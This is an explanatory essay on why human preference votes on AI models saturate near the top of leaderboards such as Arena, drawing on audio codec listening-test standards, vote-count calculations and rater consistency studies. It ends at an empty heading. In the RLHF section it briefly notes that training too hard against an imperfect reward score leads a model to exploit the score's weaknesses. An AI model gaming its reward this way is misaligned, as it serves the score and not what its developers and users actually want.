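# When human preference ratings saturate, and what audio codec listening tests offer

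## How preference votes and listening tests work

A pairwise preference vote is a person's choice between two AI models' answers to the same question. A visitor to a comparison website might ask why bread dough has to rest. Both answers correctly explain how gluten relaxes and yeast makes gas, but one is a little longer and the other ends with a tip about room temperature. The visitor has to pick one, and the next visitor might as easily pick the other. Real votes can split this evenly. On 22 November 2026, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, led the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a public website that ranks models by such votes. The gap between their ratings implies that voters choose Carbon's answer over Argon's about 51 times in 100.

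AI developers use preference votes to train and rank models, but a 51 to 49 split helps little with either. Audio engineers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when sound compression became so good that many listeners could no longer hear what it had removed. They responded with strict rules for listening tests, and those rules may also help people who collect votes on text and code.

### Collecting the votes

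Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented its method and a plan to release 100,000 votes. A visitor writes a prompt, and two unnamed models chosen by the platform answer it side by side. The visitor then has four buttons to choose from: two pick a winner, one declares a tie, and one rejects both answers as bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

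Many visitors don't pick a winner. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Visitors chose the left-hand answer in 34% of them and the right-hand answer in 35%, declared a tie in 17%, and rejected both answers in 15%.

The same format is now used for work longer than chat replies. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let users submit their own datasets and compare two complete analyses, each a report with code, figures and tables. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months. Reading two such reports carefully takes far more effort than reading two paragraphs of chat, although casting a vote is just as easy.

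Evaluators ask people to choose between two answers, rather than mark each out of ten, because marks drift over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging, yet the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Relative votes therefore keep their meaning over time better than absolute verdicts do. However, they don't show how good either answer is, and even stable votes can be insensitive to differences between answers.

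### From votes to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a language model on such votes. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference votes and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

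Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the reward model is usually built. Developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred than to the answers they rejected. The survey gives an example of a vote that provides a clear training signal. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. When developers later train the language model against the scores, a penalty keeps it near its starting point, because too much training against an imperfect score leads the model to exploit the score's weaknesses.

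*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions with many acceptable answers, compared human ratings with the scores of reward models and other AI judges. It reports that the correlation drops significantly on pairs that people rate as similar in quality. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, since there is little variation to correlate with when the human ratings barely differ. But a developer with two good candidate answers needs guidance on those same pairs.

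RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert places it beside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. He describes the preference stage as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Saturated votes are therefore most harmful where a program can't check the results.

Leaderboards and reward models share one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength r and predicts the vote from the difference:

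P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has strength 1.2 and B has 1.0. The formula turns this difference of 0.2 into 55% of the votes for A. The preference margin, meaning the distance of the vote share p from one half, is then δ = p − 0.5 = 0.05. With a difference of 2, A's share would be 88%, and with equal strengths it would be exactly 50%. Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the shares unchanged, so votes can determine only the differences between strengths. In a reward model, the strength r describes a single answer to a single prompt, while on a leaderboard it describes a whole AI model. In both cases, the statistician picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

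Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. Arena says it switched to Bradley–Terry in 2023 because most language models don't change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena still displays the strengths on a chess-style scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of r in the formula above equals about 174 points on that scale (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

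Leaderboard scores can therefore be converted into expected shares of the vote. Carbon had 1,527 points and Argon had 1,520, and a 7-point lead corresponds to 51% of the votes between them. Carbon would win 54% against the tenth-place model, which had 1,501 points, and 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305. In Arena's software and IT category, the top two models were one point apart after about three million votes, so the leader would win 50.1% of the votes between them. The votes clearly separate a leading model from a small one but barely separate the leaders. Arena treats two models as tied when the ranges of ranks consistent with their scores overlap. A tie means that the votes have not separated the models, which may still differ in quality.

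Besides publishing rankings, Arena sells evaluations to AI companies and lets them try out unreleased models under code names, so votes can influence a product before its name appears on any leaderboard.

### What a rater can detect

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap in strength into a vote share, but it does not explain why a gap should produce a weak vote. Psychologists who study the senses use the psychometric curve to explain this. It plots how often an observer detects a difference between two items against the size of that difference. As the difference grows from zero, the detection rate climbs slowly, then steeply, and levels off near 100%. The discrimination limit is the smallest difference that a given rater can detect reliably under given test conditions. When the observer must choose between two options, "reliably" commonly means choosing correctly 75% of the time, halfway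 between guessing and certainty.

Guessing makes the share of votes for the better answer higher than the rate at which raters detect a difference. If a rater detects the difference in a share D of all trials and guesses in the rest, half of the guesses are right. The share of right choices is therefore p = D + (1 − D)/2, and the preference margin is δ = D/2. A rater who notices the difference one time in ten will still pick the better answer 55% of the time. For Carbon and Argon, on the generous assumption that everyone who notices a difference agrees on which answer it favours, 51% of the votes corresponds to detecting a difference in 2% of comparisons and guessing in the other 98%.

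Fradkin and colleagues come close to measuring such a curve for AI answers. They had an AI judge score every response for accuracy from 0 to 10, then used the votes to estimate how much a lower score reduces an answer's chance of winning when the style and the model stay the same. Applying the logistic formula to their estimates gives the following vote shares for a voter with average tastes.

| Accuracy score of the weaker answer | Votes for an answer scored 10 | Preference margin δ |
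|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 57% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.45 |

Voters strongly penalize bad answers but barely distinguish between good ones. Most answers were already good, with 56% scoring 9 or 10, even though newer models have since overtaken the ones that wrote them. Length affected votes more than the last few points of accuracy did. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical rival wins 60% of the votes, while a perfect answer wins 57% against one scored 7.

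The true curve may be somewhat steeper than the table suggests, because the AI judge makes mistakes, and errors in the scores tend to flatten any relation between scores and votes. A second AI judge put an estimated 81% of responses in the same band of low, middle or high accuracy as the first judge did. A more serious problem is that the estimates imply 16% of users give accuracy no weight, and their votes alone don't show whether they missed the errors or saw them and didn't mind.

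Ratings are saturated when they no longer separate systems, although the systems may still differ. This happens when the remaining differences fall below the raters' discrimination limit, which depends on the raters and the conditions as well as on the answers. A programmer who runs two pieces of code may find within a minute a fault that someone skimming the same code would never see. An experimenter can therefore sometimes undo saturation by changing who votes or how they compare the answers.

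More discerning raters can sometimes break an even split in preference votes, but only if the original voters missed a real difference. They won't help if the systems are equally good, or if voters see the difference but disagree about which they prefer. For example, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table wins 54% of votes against an otherwise identical answer without one, yet 42% of users would rather not have the table.

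### Codecs and the people who listen to them

A codec is a method that compresses and restores sound, usually with some loss. Music on a compact disc takes about 1.4 million bits per second. A streaming codec can use roughly a tenth of that, largely because it uses few bits for detail that listeners wouldn't hear, such as faint sounds that louder ones mask.

A simple meter that adds up the errors in the waveform counts noise underneath a drum stroke as heavily as noise in a quiet passage, but a listener hears only the noise in the quiet passage, so the meter is a poor measure of how a codec sounds. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telecommunications and broadcasting, notes in *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) that classical objective methods may not be adequate for advanced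 codecs. Its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes listening tests as still the most reliable way to measure audio quality.

Codec designers hope to achieve transparency, meaning that listeners cannot tell coded sound from the original. The ITU observes that as codecs improve, fewer people have the expertise to hear the remaining faults, and someone who was expert enough for an earlier test may not be for the next. The grades of listeners who hear no difference then add statistical noise, which can mask real differences that other listeners do hear. Much the same applies at the top of a model leaderboard, where fewer voters can tell the models apart and the votes of those who can't may hide differences that others notice.

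The two main standards for such tests are ITU-R BS.1116 and ITU-R BS.1534. BS.1116, first issued in 1994, is for systems whose faults are so small that people miss them unless the experimenter rigorously controls the conditions. Engineers use it to learn whether expert listeners can hear any fault and, if so, how much it annoys them. BS.1534, first issued in 2001 and better known as MUSHRA (for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), is for intermediate quality, such as audio compressed for a slow internet connection. Engineers use it to grade systems with plainly audible faults, because BS.1116 is poor at distinguishing small differences at the bottom of its scale.

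ITU warns that using BS.1116 on large, obvious faults wastes effort and may even give less reliable results than a simpler test. For MUSHRA, ITU ideally wants scores between 20 and 80. If most systems score between 80 and 100, the test may have saturated and the results may be invalid. The likely reasons are untrained listeners, undemanding material or the wrong choice of test. Arena, by contrast, gives voters the same four buttons whether the two models are 1 point apart or 222.

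Both standards use hidden references (unmarked copies of the original among the items to be graded) and call for listeners with proven skill, and MUSHRA always includes anchors, which are items degraded in a known way. The original recording is the only part of this that is specific to sound. In a BS.1116 test, any difference a listener hears between the coded version and the original counts as a fault, so a listener who detects a difference has also judged which version is better. The two answers about bread dough have no original to be compared with, and a reader who notices exactly how they differ must still decide which is better. Some of the engineers' procedures depend on an original and others do not, so the practical question is which of them can restore information to human votes on AI output.

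## Measuring how much information the votes still carry

Two models can split the votes evenly for five reasons. They may be equally good. Raters may be unable to tell the models' answers apart. The prompts may fail to bring out a difference that other prompts would show. Raters may see the difference but want opposite things, so their votes cancel. Or there may be too few votes to show a real lead. Collecting more votes helps only in the last case, so it is worth finding out which explanation applies before hiring more raters.

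| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The models are equally good | The split stays even with many votes, better raters and harder prompts |
| Raters cannot tell the answers apart | Ties are common, and a rater who sees the same pair again often reverses the choice; skilled raters produce a lead |
| The prompts do not bring out the difference | The answers to these prompts look alike; a lead appears on other prompts |
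| Tastes differ and cancel | Each rater makes the same choice twice, but raters disagree with one another |
| There are too few votes | The votes are still compatible with a wide range of margins |

A second round of voting can help show whether an even split comes from guessing or from taste. Suppose 20 people vote on the two answers about bread dough and split 10 to 10. A week later they vote again, with the answers on swapped sides. If everyone picks the same answer as before, they have real and opposite tastes. If about half of them switch, they were probably guessing. Either way, the total may be 10 to 10 both times, so a leaderboard that collects one vote per visitor and prompt can't tell guessing from taste.

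Equality is the hardest explanation to establish because the experimenter must first rule out the other four. More votes narrow the range of possible margins but never shrink it to exactly zero, so the experimenter has to decide in advance how small a lead to treat as equality.

### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose that the votes are independent and that the experimenter drops ties. Near an even split, chance alone moves a model's share of n votes by a standard error of about 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter announces a difference when the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. To have a 90% chance of getting that far, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Therefore

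δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 3.24²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends planning preference tests by dividing 2.63 by the square of the margin, which is the model's true win rate minus 0.5. A model that truly wins 56% of the votes has a margin of 0.06, so showing its lead takes 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 votes. A model that wins 52% has a third of that margin and needs nine times as many votes, or 6,575. DSArena collected less than a third of that many votes in four months.

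In information theory, the same relation is the average evidence that one vote provides against an even split, which is about 2.9δ² bits for small margins. A vote provides roughly 0.3 bits when a pair splits 82 to 18, but only 0.0003 bits, about a thousandth as much, when it splits 51 to 49.

Better raters can save many votes because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If raters notice a difference in 4% of comparisons, agree on which answer is better in those, and guess in the rest, the margin is 0.02 and the test needs 6,575 votes. If they notice one in 20% of comparisons, the margin is 0.10 and the test needs only 263.

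Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed margin into the formula, but a margin estimated from so few votes is an unreliable basis for planning. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which model is ahead. It seems safer to start from the smallest lead that would change a decision and then check whether the budget covers enough votes to detect it.

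The rule is also a best case because it assumes independent votes. Votes can share a source of error, such as the habits of a small panel or the quirks of a single prompt. Lee calculates that if all votes have a correlation of 0.001 with each other, any number of them is worth fewer than 1,000 independent votes. Detecting a margin of 0.05 with 90% power requires 1,051 independent votes, so a test with that correlation could never reach 90% power, however long it ran. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, where nearly every vote on a pair of models had its own prompt. Correlated votes are a greater concern for a company that shows 50 fixed prompts to 20 contractors.

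### How common close pairs are

Lee applied the rule to votes from Chatbot Arena and three other public collections. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of structured questions instead of visitors' own prompts. Pick-a-Pic compares generated images. In BigCodeArena, voters compare programs and can run them before choosing. Lee called a comparison close if the leader won no more than 60% of the decisive votes, which is a margin of at most 0.10. The last column below shows the result of applying the 2.63/δ² rule to the median margin among the close comparisons.

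| Collection | Comparisons | Close | Median margin of the close ones | Votes needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 34 model pairs | 17.6% | 0.072 | about 510 |
| MT-Bench (chat, fixed questions) | 15 model pairs | 20% | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a model pair | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena (code) | 66 model pairs | 41% | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

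The high figure for code is surprising, since running a program ought to expose its faults. Lee's explanation is that people also judge code by its readability, efficiency and interface, which running it does not settle. But the counts aren't strictly comparable, because the Chatbot Arena pairs each had at least 200 decisive votes, while Lee included code pairs with as few as ten. With ten votes, a program that truly wins 70% of the time will get between four and six of them about a third of the time, and the pair will then look close. Two evenly matched programs will look clearly different about as often. The Chatbot Arena figure is uncertain because it covers only 34 pairs, and 17.6% of them is just six pairs.

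The median tie rate was 11.4% among all well-sampled model pairs in Chatbot Arena and 21.1% among the close pairs. Tracking the tie rate is therefore an easy way to spot when votes may be carrying less information, although it doesn't show whether the answers are equally good or the voters are missing a difference. Close pairs also tended to stay close. Lee found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the margin in the first 50 votes and the final margin, with no drift in either direction. Extra votes made the estimates more precise but did not reveal differences that early voters had missed.

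### Spreading the votes over prompts

Evidence grows with the square of the margin, so an experimenter might try to save votes by concentrating on the prompts where two models differ most. Lee analyses a two-stage version of this idea. The experimenter first collects a few votes on every type of prompt, then collects the rest only on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins.

The two-stage scheme can help only if a few types of prompt contain most of the difference between the models. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no scheme can do substantially better than giving each type votes in proportion to how often it occurs, because any other scheme neglects some type, and the whole difference might lie in that type.

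Lee then replayed existing votes under both schemes. On Chatbot Arena, two-stage voting did not help on average and sometimes did harm, because the first stage used up votes and produced noisy estimates. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Both rates are too low for a planned test. Lee had to sort the Chatbot Arena prompts by coarse types such as language, because hardly any prompt appeared twice for the same pair. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore weak evidence about whether it would help to sort prompts by difficulty or write new ones to expose a suspected fault.

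A fixed set of questions may also make the votes less noisy. Lee measured how much the result varied from prompt to prompt for model pairs that appeared in both collections. The variance was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena (median 0.102) as on MT-Bench (median 0.066). Lee concludes that curated prompts and structured tasks make each vote more informative.

The true advantage is probably smaller than 1.5. With one vote per prompt, a model's share on that prompt is either 0% or 100%, so differences between voters look like differences between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, so Lee could exclude 0.015 of its variance as disagreement within a question. Adding that back lowers the ratio to roughly 1.3. The median margin in the paper is also smaller for MT-Bench (0.285) than for Chatbot Arena (0.321), although Lee says MT-Bench produces larger margins. Curation may well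 help, but these data are only weak evidence of how much.

### What one rater's judgement is worth

Individual raters add a lot of noise. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured this noise on 100 exchanges from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with 21 language models. Each exchange had two competing answers. One group of raters read the answers, and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. The raters marked every answer from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) on a slider that hid the number, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. Of the 106 participants, 12 failed a check in which one answer was nonsense. The remaining 94 supplied about nine marks per answer in each format.

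The study reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from chance or differences between raters. It would be 1 if all raters gave each answer the same mark. For a single rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of about nine raters, it rose to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio.

This improvement follows a standard formula. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). Three raters would have a reliability of 0.49, and reaching 0.90 would take almost 30 raters. Datasets for training AI models typically have around three annotators per item, according to *Artificial Hivemind*.

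Ratings of near-equal answers would be even less reliable, because the intraclass correlation depends on how much the answers differ. Broukhim and colleagues chose a quarter of their exchanges for large differences in length, and the models varied too. If answer quality had varied half as much and the raters had been equally noisy, the reliability would have been about 0.07 for one rater and 0.42 for nine.

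Even a fairly reliable average may hold only for one way of presenting the answers. When Broukhim and colleagues compared the average marks of readers and listeners, the two groups favoured the same answer in 53 of the 100 exchanges, about what chance would produce. The groups agreed more often when the researchers counted only exchanges with a clear winner, so near-ties explain part of the disagreement. But switching from reading to listening also changed preferences by different amounts on different prompts, which can change the winner of a close pair.

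### How alike the answers are

An experimenter can check whether two models' answers differ before collecting any votes. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, proposed a measure for this, which they called separability. Each model answers the same prompt several times. A program then scores how similar the answers are within each model (s_AA and s_BB) and between the two models (s_AB). Separability is

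max(s_AA, s_BB) − s_AB

The measure is high if at least one model keeps giving similar answers and the other model's answers differ from them. It is low if all the answers look alike, or if both models vary so much that their answers overlap.

The test of the measure used summaries by models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B. Raters saw five pairs of summaries of the same text, with a fresh summary from each model in every pair. On 100 news articles, raters chose the same model all five times in only 46% of cases. Random choices would do so 6% of the time, so the raters weren't choosing at random. Still, in more than half of the cases, showing a rater a different sample from the same two models could have changed the vote. Most raters switched between models when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half did when it was around 0.4.

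Low separability suggests that readers will struggle to tell the answers apart, but it does not show that the answers are equally good. Two programs can score as almost identical on a similarity measure even when a single wrong character stops one of them from working. Ghosh and colleagues tested only English summaries, where a small change in wording rarely matters so much.

Models from different developers can also give very similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. The researchers had 25 models answer 100 of these questions 50 times each, then compared the answers using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored 10% to 20%, but the paper notes that this isn't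 a matched baseline, because answers to the same question naturally have more in common.

Other results in the paper don't depend on that baseline. When the researchers asked models for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. For each question, the researchers also picked out the 50 answers most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 would come from a single model if every model had its own style.

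Infinity-Chat also includes 500 pairs of answers, each compared by 25 people. They often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. The paper attributes this to personal taste. That is plausible for mottos and metaphors, but each person judged a pair only once, so the votes can't rule out guessing. Having the same people repeat even a small part of the comparisons would have helped to distinguish taste from guessing.

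### The leaderboard in November 2026

Arena's scores come with margins of error, which show how firmly the votes support each gap between models. The table shows part of the text leaderboard that Arena published in mid-November 2026, with the names of the top five taken from its 18 November snapshot. The possible ranks are the best and worst places a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

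| Place | Model | Score | Possible ranks | Votes Carbon would win against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 3–10 | 53.2% |
| 20 | a Moonshot model | 1,487 ± 4 | 11–32 | 55.6% |
| 50 | a SpaceXAI model | 1,471 ± 4 | 29–61 | 57.8% |
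| 100 | a DeepSeek model | 1,439 ± 4 | 87–117 | 62.3% |

Carbon was new and had only 4,273 votes, so its score is the least certain. If the errors in the top two scores are independent, Carbon's lead over Argon is 4 points, give or take 11, and Carbon would win between 49% and 52% of the votes between them. The votes show that voters have no strong preference for either model, though they don't establish which is ahead. More votes would therefore not reveal a large lead. If one model is much better, then voters are missing the difference, their prompts don't reveal it, or their differing tastes cancel it out.

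Arena has meanwhile found a way to collect more votes. Since March, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and these votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The prompts are longer and harder, which may help to bring out differences between models. The votes also brought two new biases, because voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry formula to correct for both. Such corrections matter most near the top of the rankings, where an uncorrected bias affecting one vote in a hundred could be as large as the leader's margin.

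Counting ties as half-wins brings the scores closer together. Arena also publishes a version of the table without ties, which excludes 23% of Carbon's votes and 24% of Argon's. In that version, Carbon's expected share against the model in 50th place rises from 58% to 60%, but the two leaders remain close, with Carbon only 3 points ahead of Argon. The tie rate has also become harder to interpret, because comparisons that begin in ordinary chats contribute only decisive votes.

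### Local or widespread

Lee's figures also support a more optimistic reading. The median margin among the well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs was 0.321, so the better model won 82% of the decisive votes. At that margin, 26 votes are enough. Three quarters of the pairs had margins of at least 0.19, which would require at most 73 votes. On this reading, human voting works well with few votes in most cases, and saturation is a problem only for close pairs. This reading is right for many practical questions, such as whether a small, cheap model is noticeably worse than a leading one.

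But the median depends heavily on which pairs are in the sample. Lee points out that pairs with a clear winner tend to keep being evaluated, so they are more likely to reach the 200 votes needed for inclusion. The margins are stable from early to late votes, but that comparison only includes pairs in the sample, so it doesn't remove this bias. The median is also imprecise because it comes from 34 pairs, and Lee gives a 95% interval from 0.216 to 0.371.

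The spread of ability among the models matters even more. A margin of 0.321 corresponds to 265 points on Arena's scale, which is the gap between first place and 249th in its November table without ties. Few developers need human votes to compare models that far apart. Developers want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, or whether their model has caught up with a rival's. By Lee's threshold of 0.10, any two of the top 49 models in that table count as a close pair.

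Close pairs aren't necessarily saturated. Arena has tens of thousands of votes on many models and can separate first place from 20th with confidence. Most teams can collect far fewer votes. With 500 decisive votes, a developer could reliably separate Carbon only from models in 24th place or lower.

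## Hidden references and identical pairs

A preference vote has no correct answer to check it against, so no one can tell from a single vote whether the rater was guessing. Every trial in a BS.1116 listening test includes a hidden reference, and a listener who marks it down has made a mistake.

### One trial, step by step

One listener at a time hears three versions of a music or speech excerpt, usually 10 to 25 seconds long. The listener knows that version A is always the original. Versions B and C are the original again and a coded copy of it, in random order.

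The listener can switch between the versions at any moment and repeat the excerpt as often as needed. Switching takes about 40 milliseconds because the ITU wants listeners to rely only on short-term memory of the sound.

The listener then grades how much B and C each differ from A, to one decimal place. A grade of 5.0 means the difference is imperceptible, 4.0 perceptible but not annoying, 3.0 slightly annoying, 2.0 annoying and 1.0 very annoying. Exactly one of the two versions should get 5.0. ITU added this rule to make listeners commit to a best guess, because some cautious listeners gave 5.0 to both versions even when they could hear a tiny fault.

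A listener may think B or C sounds better than the original. ITU's instructions treat this as a perceptible difference, to be graded between 4.0 and 4.9. The scale therefore measures closeness to the original, and a codec that makes the music more pleasant can't raise its grade that way.

The result of a trial is the difference grade, the grade for the coded version minus the grade for the hidden reference. It is negative when the listener correctly picks out the coded version. Here are five trials by one listener, with invented numbers.

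| Excerpt | Coded version | Hidden reference | Difference grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castanets | 3.8 | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| Violin | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Speech | 5.0 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Harpsichord | 4.1 | 5.0 | −0.9 |
| Choir | 4.7 | 5.0 | −0.3 |

Her mean difference grade is −2.5/5 = −0.5. She was wrong about the speech, where she heard a fault in the original, but right about the other four.

Suppose a second listener hears no differences. He takes off the same amounts (1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3) but chooses between B and C at random. Each deduction d is as likely to fall on the hidden reference as on the coded version, so it contributes +d or −d with equal probability, and his expected mean is zero. For example, his scores might be +1.2, −0.4, −0.3, −0.9 and +0.3, with a mean of −0.02.

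Five trials are too few to tell these two listeners apart with confidence. If a listener is guessing, all 32 patterns of plus and minus signs are equally likely. Three of them give a mean of −0.5 or lower, so a guesser would match the first listener's result about 9% of the time. ITU suggests 10 to 15 trials in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and a full test may have several sessions. The experimenter can then exclude listeners whose difference grades look like guessing.

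### What an answer lacks

The question of why bread dough has to rest has many good answers, and none of them is a reference in the way version A is. A rater who marked answers down for differing from one chosen answer would penalize clearer explanations as well as worse ones.

The original in a codec test sets a standard of quality and gives the experimenter trials with a known outcome. In preference ratings, these trials are easier to replace than the standard. Identical pairs, repeated pairs, problems with checkable solutions and hidden expert answers can each partly replace them.

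### Identical and repeated pairs

An identical pair shows raters the same answer twice. They should call it a tie or, if they have to choose, split evenly between left and right. If they choose the left-hand copy 56% of the time, they have a bias towards that side, and the experimenter can correct for it in the real comparisons. If they have a tie button and still name a winner in 30% of identical pairs, many of their votes on near-equal systems may also not reflect any difference between the answers.

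Identical pairs don't show whether a rater can detect a real difference. Someone who presses "tie" every time without reading gets all of them right. BS.1116 avoids this problem because each trial contains a coded version as well as a hidden copy of the reference, and the listener isn't allowed to give both of them 5.0.

With text, unlike sound, a rater can see at a glance that two short answers match word for word, and will probably realize that the pair is a check. Exact copies are harder to spot in long reports or programs. For short answers, the experimenter can instead use two wordings with the same meaning, but a rater may have a good reason to prefer one, so a tie is no longer the only right outcome.

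Repeating a pair, as in the second round of votes on the bread dough answers, measures consistency. Suppose a rater sees a difference in a fifth of all pairs, always the same ones, and guesses in the rest. She will repeat her choice in 20% of pairs because she sees the difference and in another 40% by luck, or 60% in total. A pure guesser would repeat 50% of choices. By the 2.63/δ² rule, telling these two raters apart takes 263 repeated pairs. That is a lot to ask of one person, so repeats are more practical for checking a whole panel, whose members can share the work.

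A rater can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Someone who always votes for the longer answer will make the same choice every time.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Some evidence on consistency comes from people who scored items one at a time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the human feedback used in RLHF may often not reflect genuine preferences. They searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. The datasets were PRISM, in which people scored AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

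The researchers found matching items with software that measures similarity of meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same request twice. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more, as 136 of 683 pairs did in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 did in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because all 673 pairs of scores come from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of those, one request was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the requests in each pair equivalent in meaning. Those three pairs produced 281 pairs of scores.

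| Gap between one person's scores for equivalent requests | Share |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request of the same kind. However, three pairs of requests are a small sample for estimating how often this happens in general, and people could reasonably disagree about whether two wordings are equally harmful.

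PRISM's 20% inconsistency rate may not be reliable, because it is hard to reconcile with the gaps the paper reports. The average gap over all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If 80% of the pairs had gaps below 15, the other 20% would need to average at least 58. But 44 of the inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, answers and models, and their gaps averaged only 35.

The researchers selected those 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often ratings are inconsistent. In one case, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning scores from people who had no real opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps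 because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Pairwise votes may be more stable than these scores. A rater who is harsher on some days will give the same answer different scores, but may still prefer it to the same alternative. Measuring how stable the votes are requires having raters judge the same pairs more than once.

Consistency is also a poor guide to which raters are right. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Careful raters may notice more harm, but a person who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 will also look very consistent without being careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

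### Problems with a checkable solution

To test whether raters can detect errors, the experimenter needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Programming and mathematics offer many such pairs. Suppose two functions both sort a list, but one crashes when the list is empty. If a rater picks the working function in 70% of pairs like this, the earlier formula implies that she detects the fault in 40% of them and guesses in the rest.

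This kind of problem also allows the closest copy of a BS.1116 trial. The experimenter openly shows a correct solution as A, along with rewritten versions B and C. One of these does exactly the same as A, and the other contains a fault. The rater has to say which one departs from A. Unlike a codec's output, both versions look different from A on the page, so the rater has to work out what the code does.

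The method depends on the reference solution being correct, which isn't guaranteed. It also tests only one kind of skill. A programmer who reliably finds crashes may be no better than anyone else at noticing a misleading explanation or a patronizing tone. Developers hardly need votes to rank systems on problems that a program can check, so these problems are mainly useful for testing the raters, who then vote on questions that a program can't check.

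### Hidden expert answers

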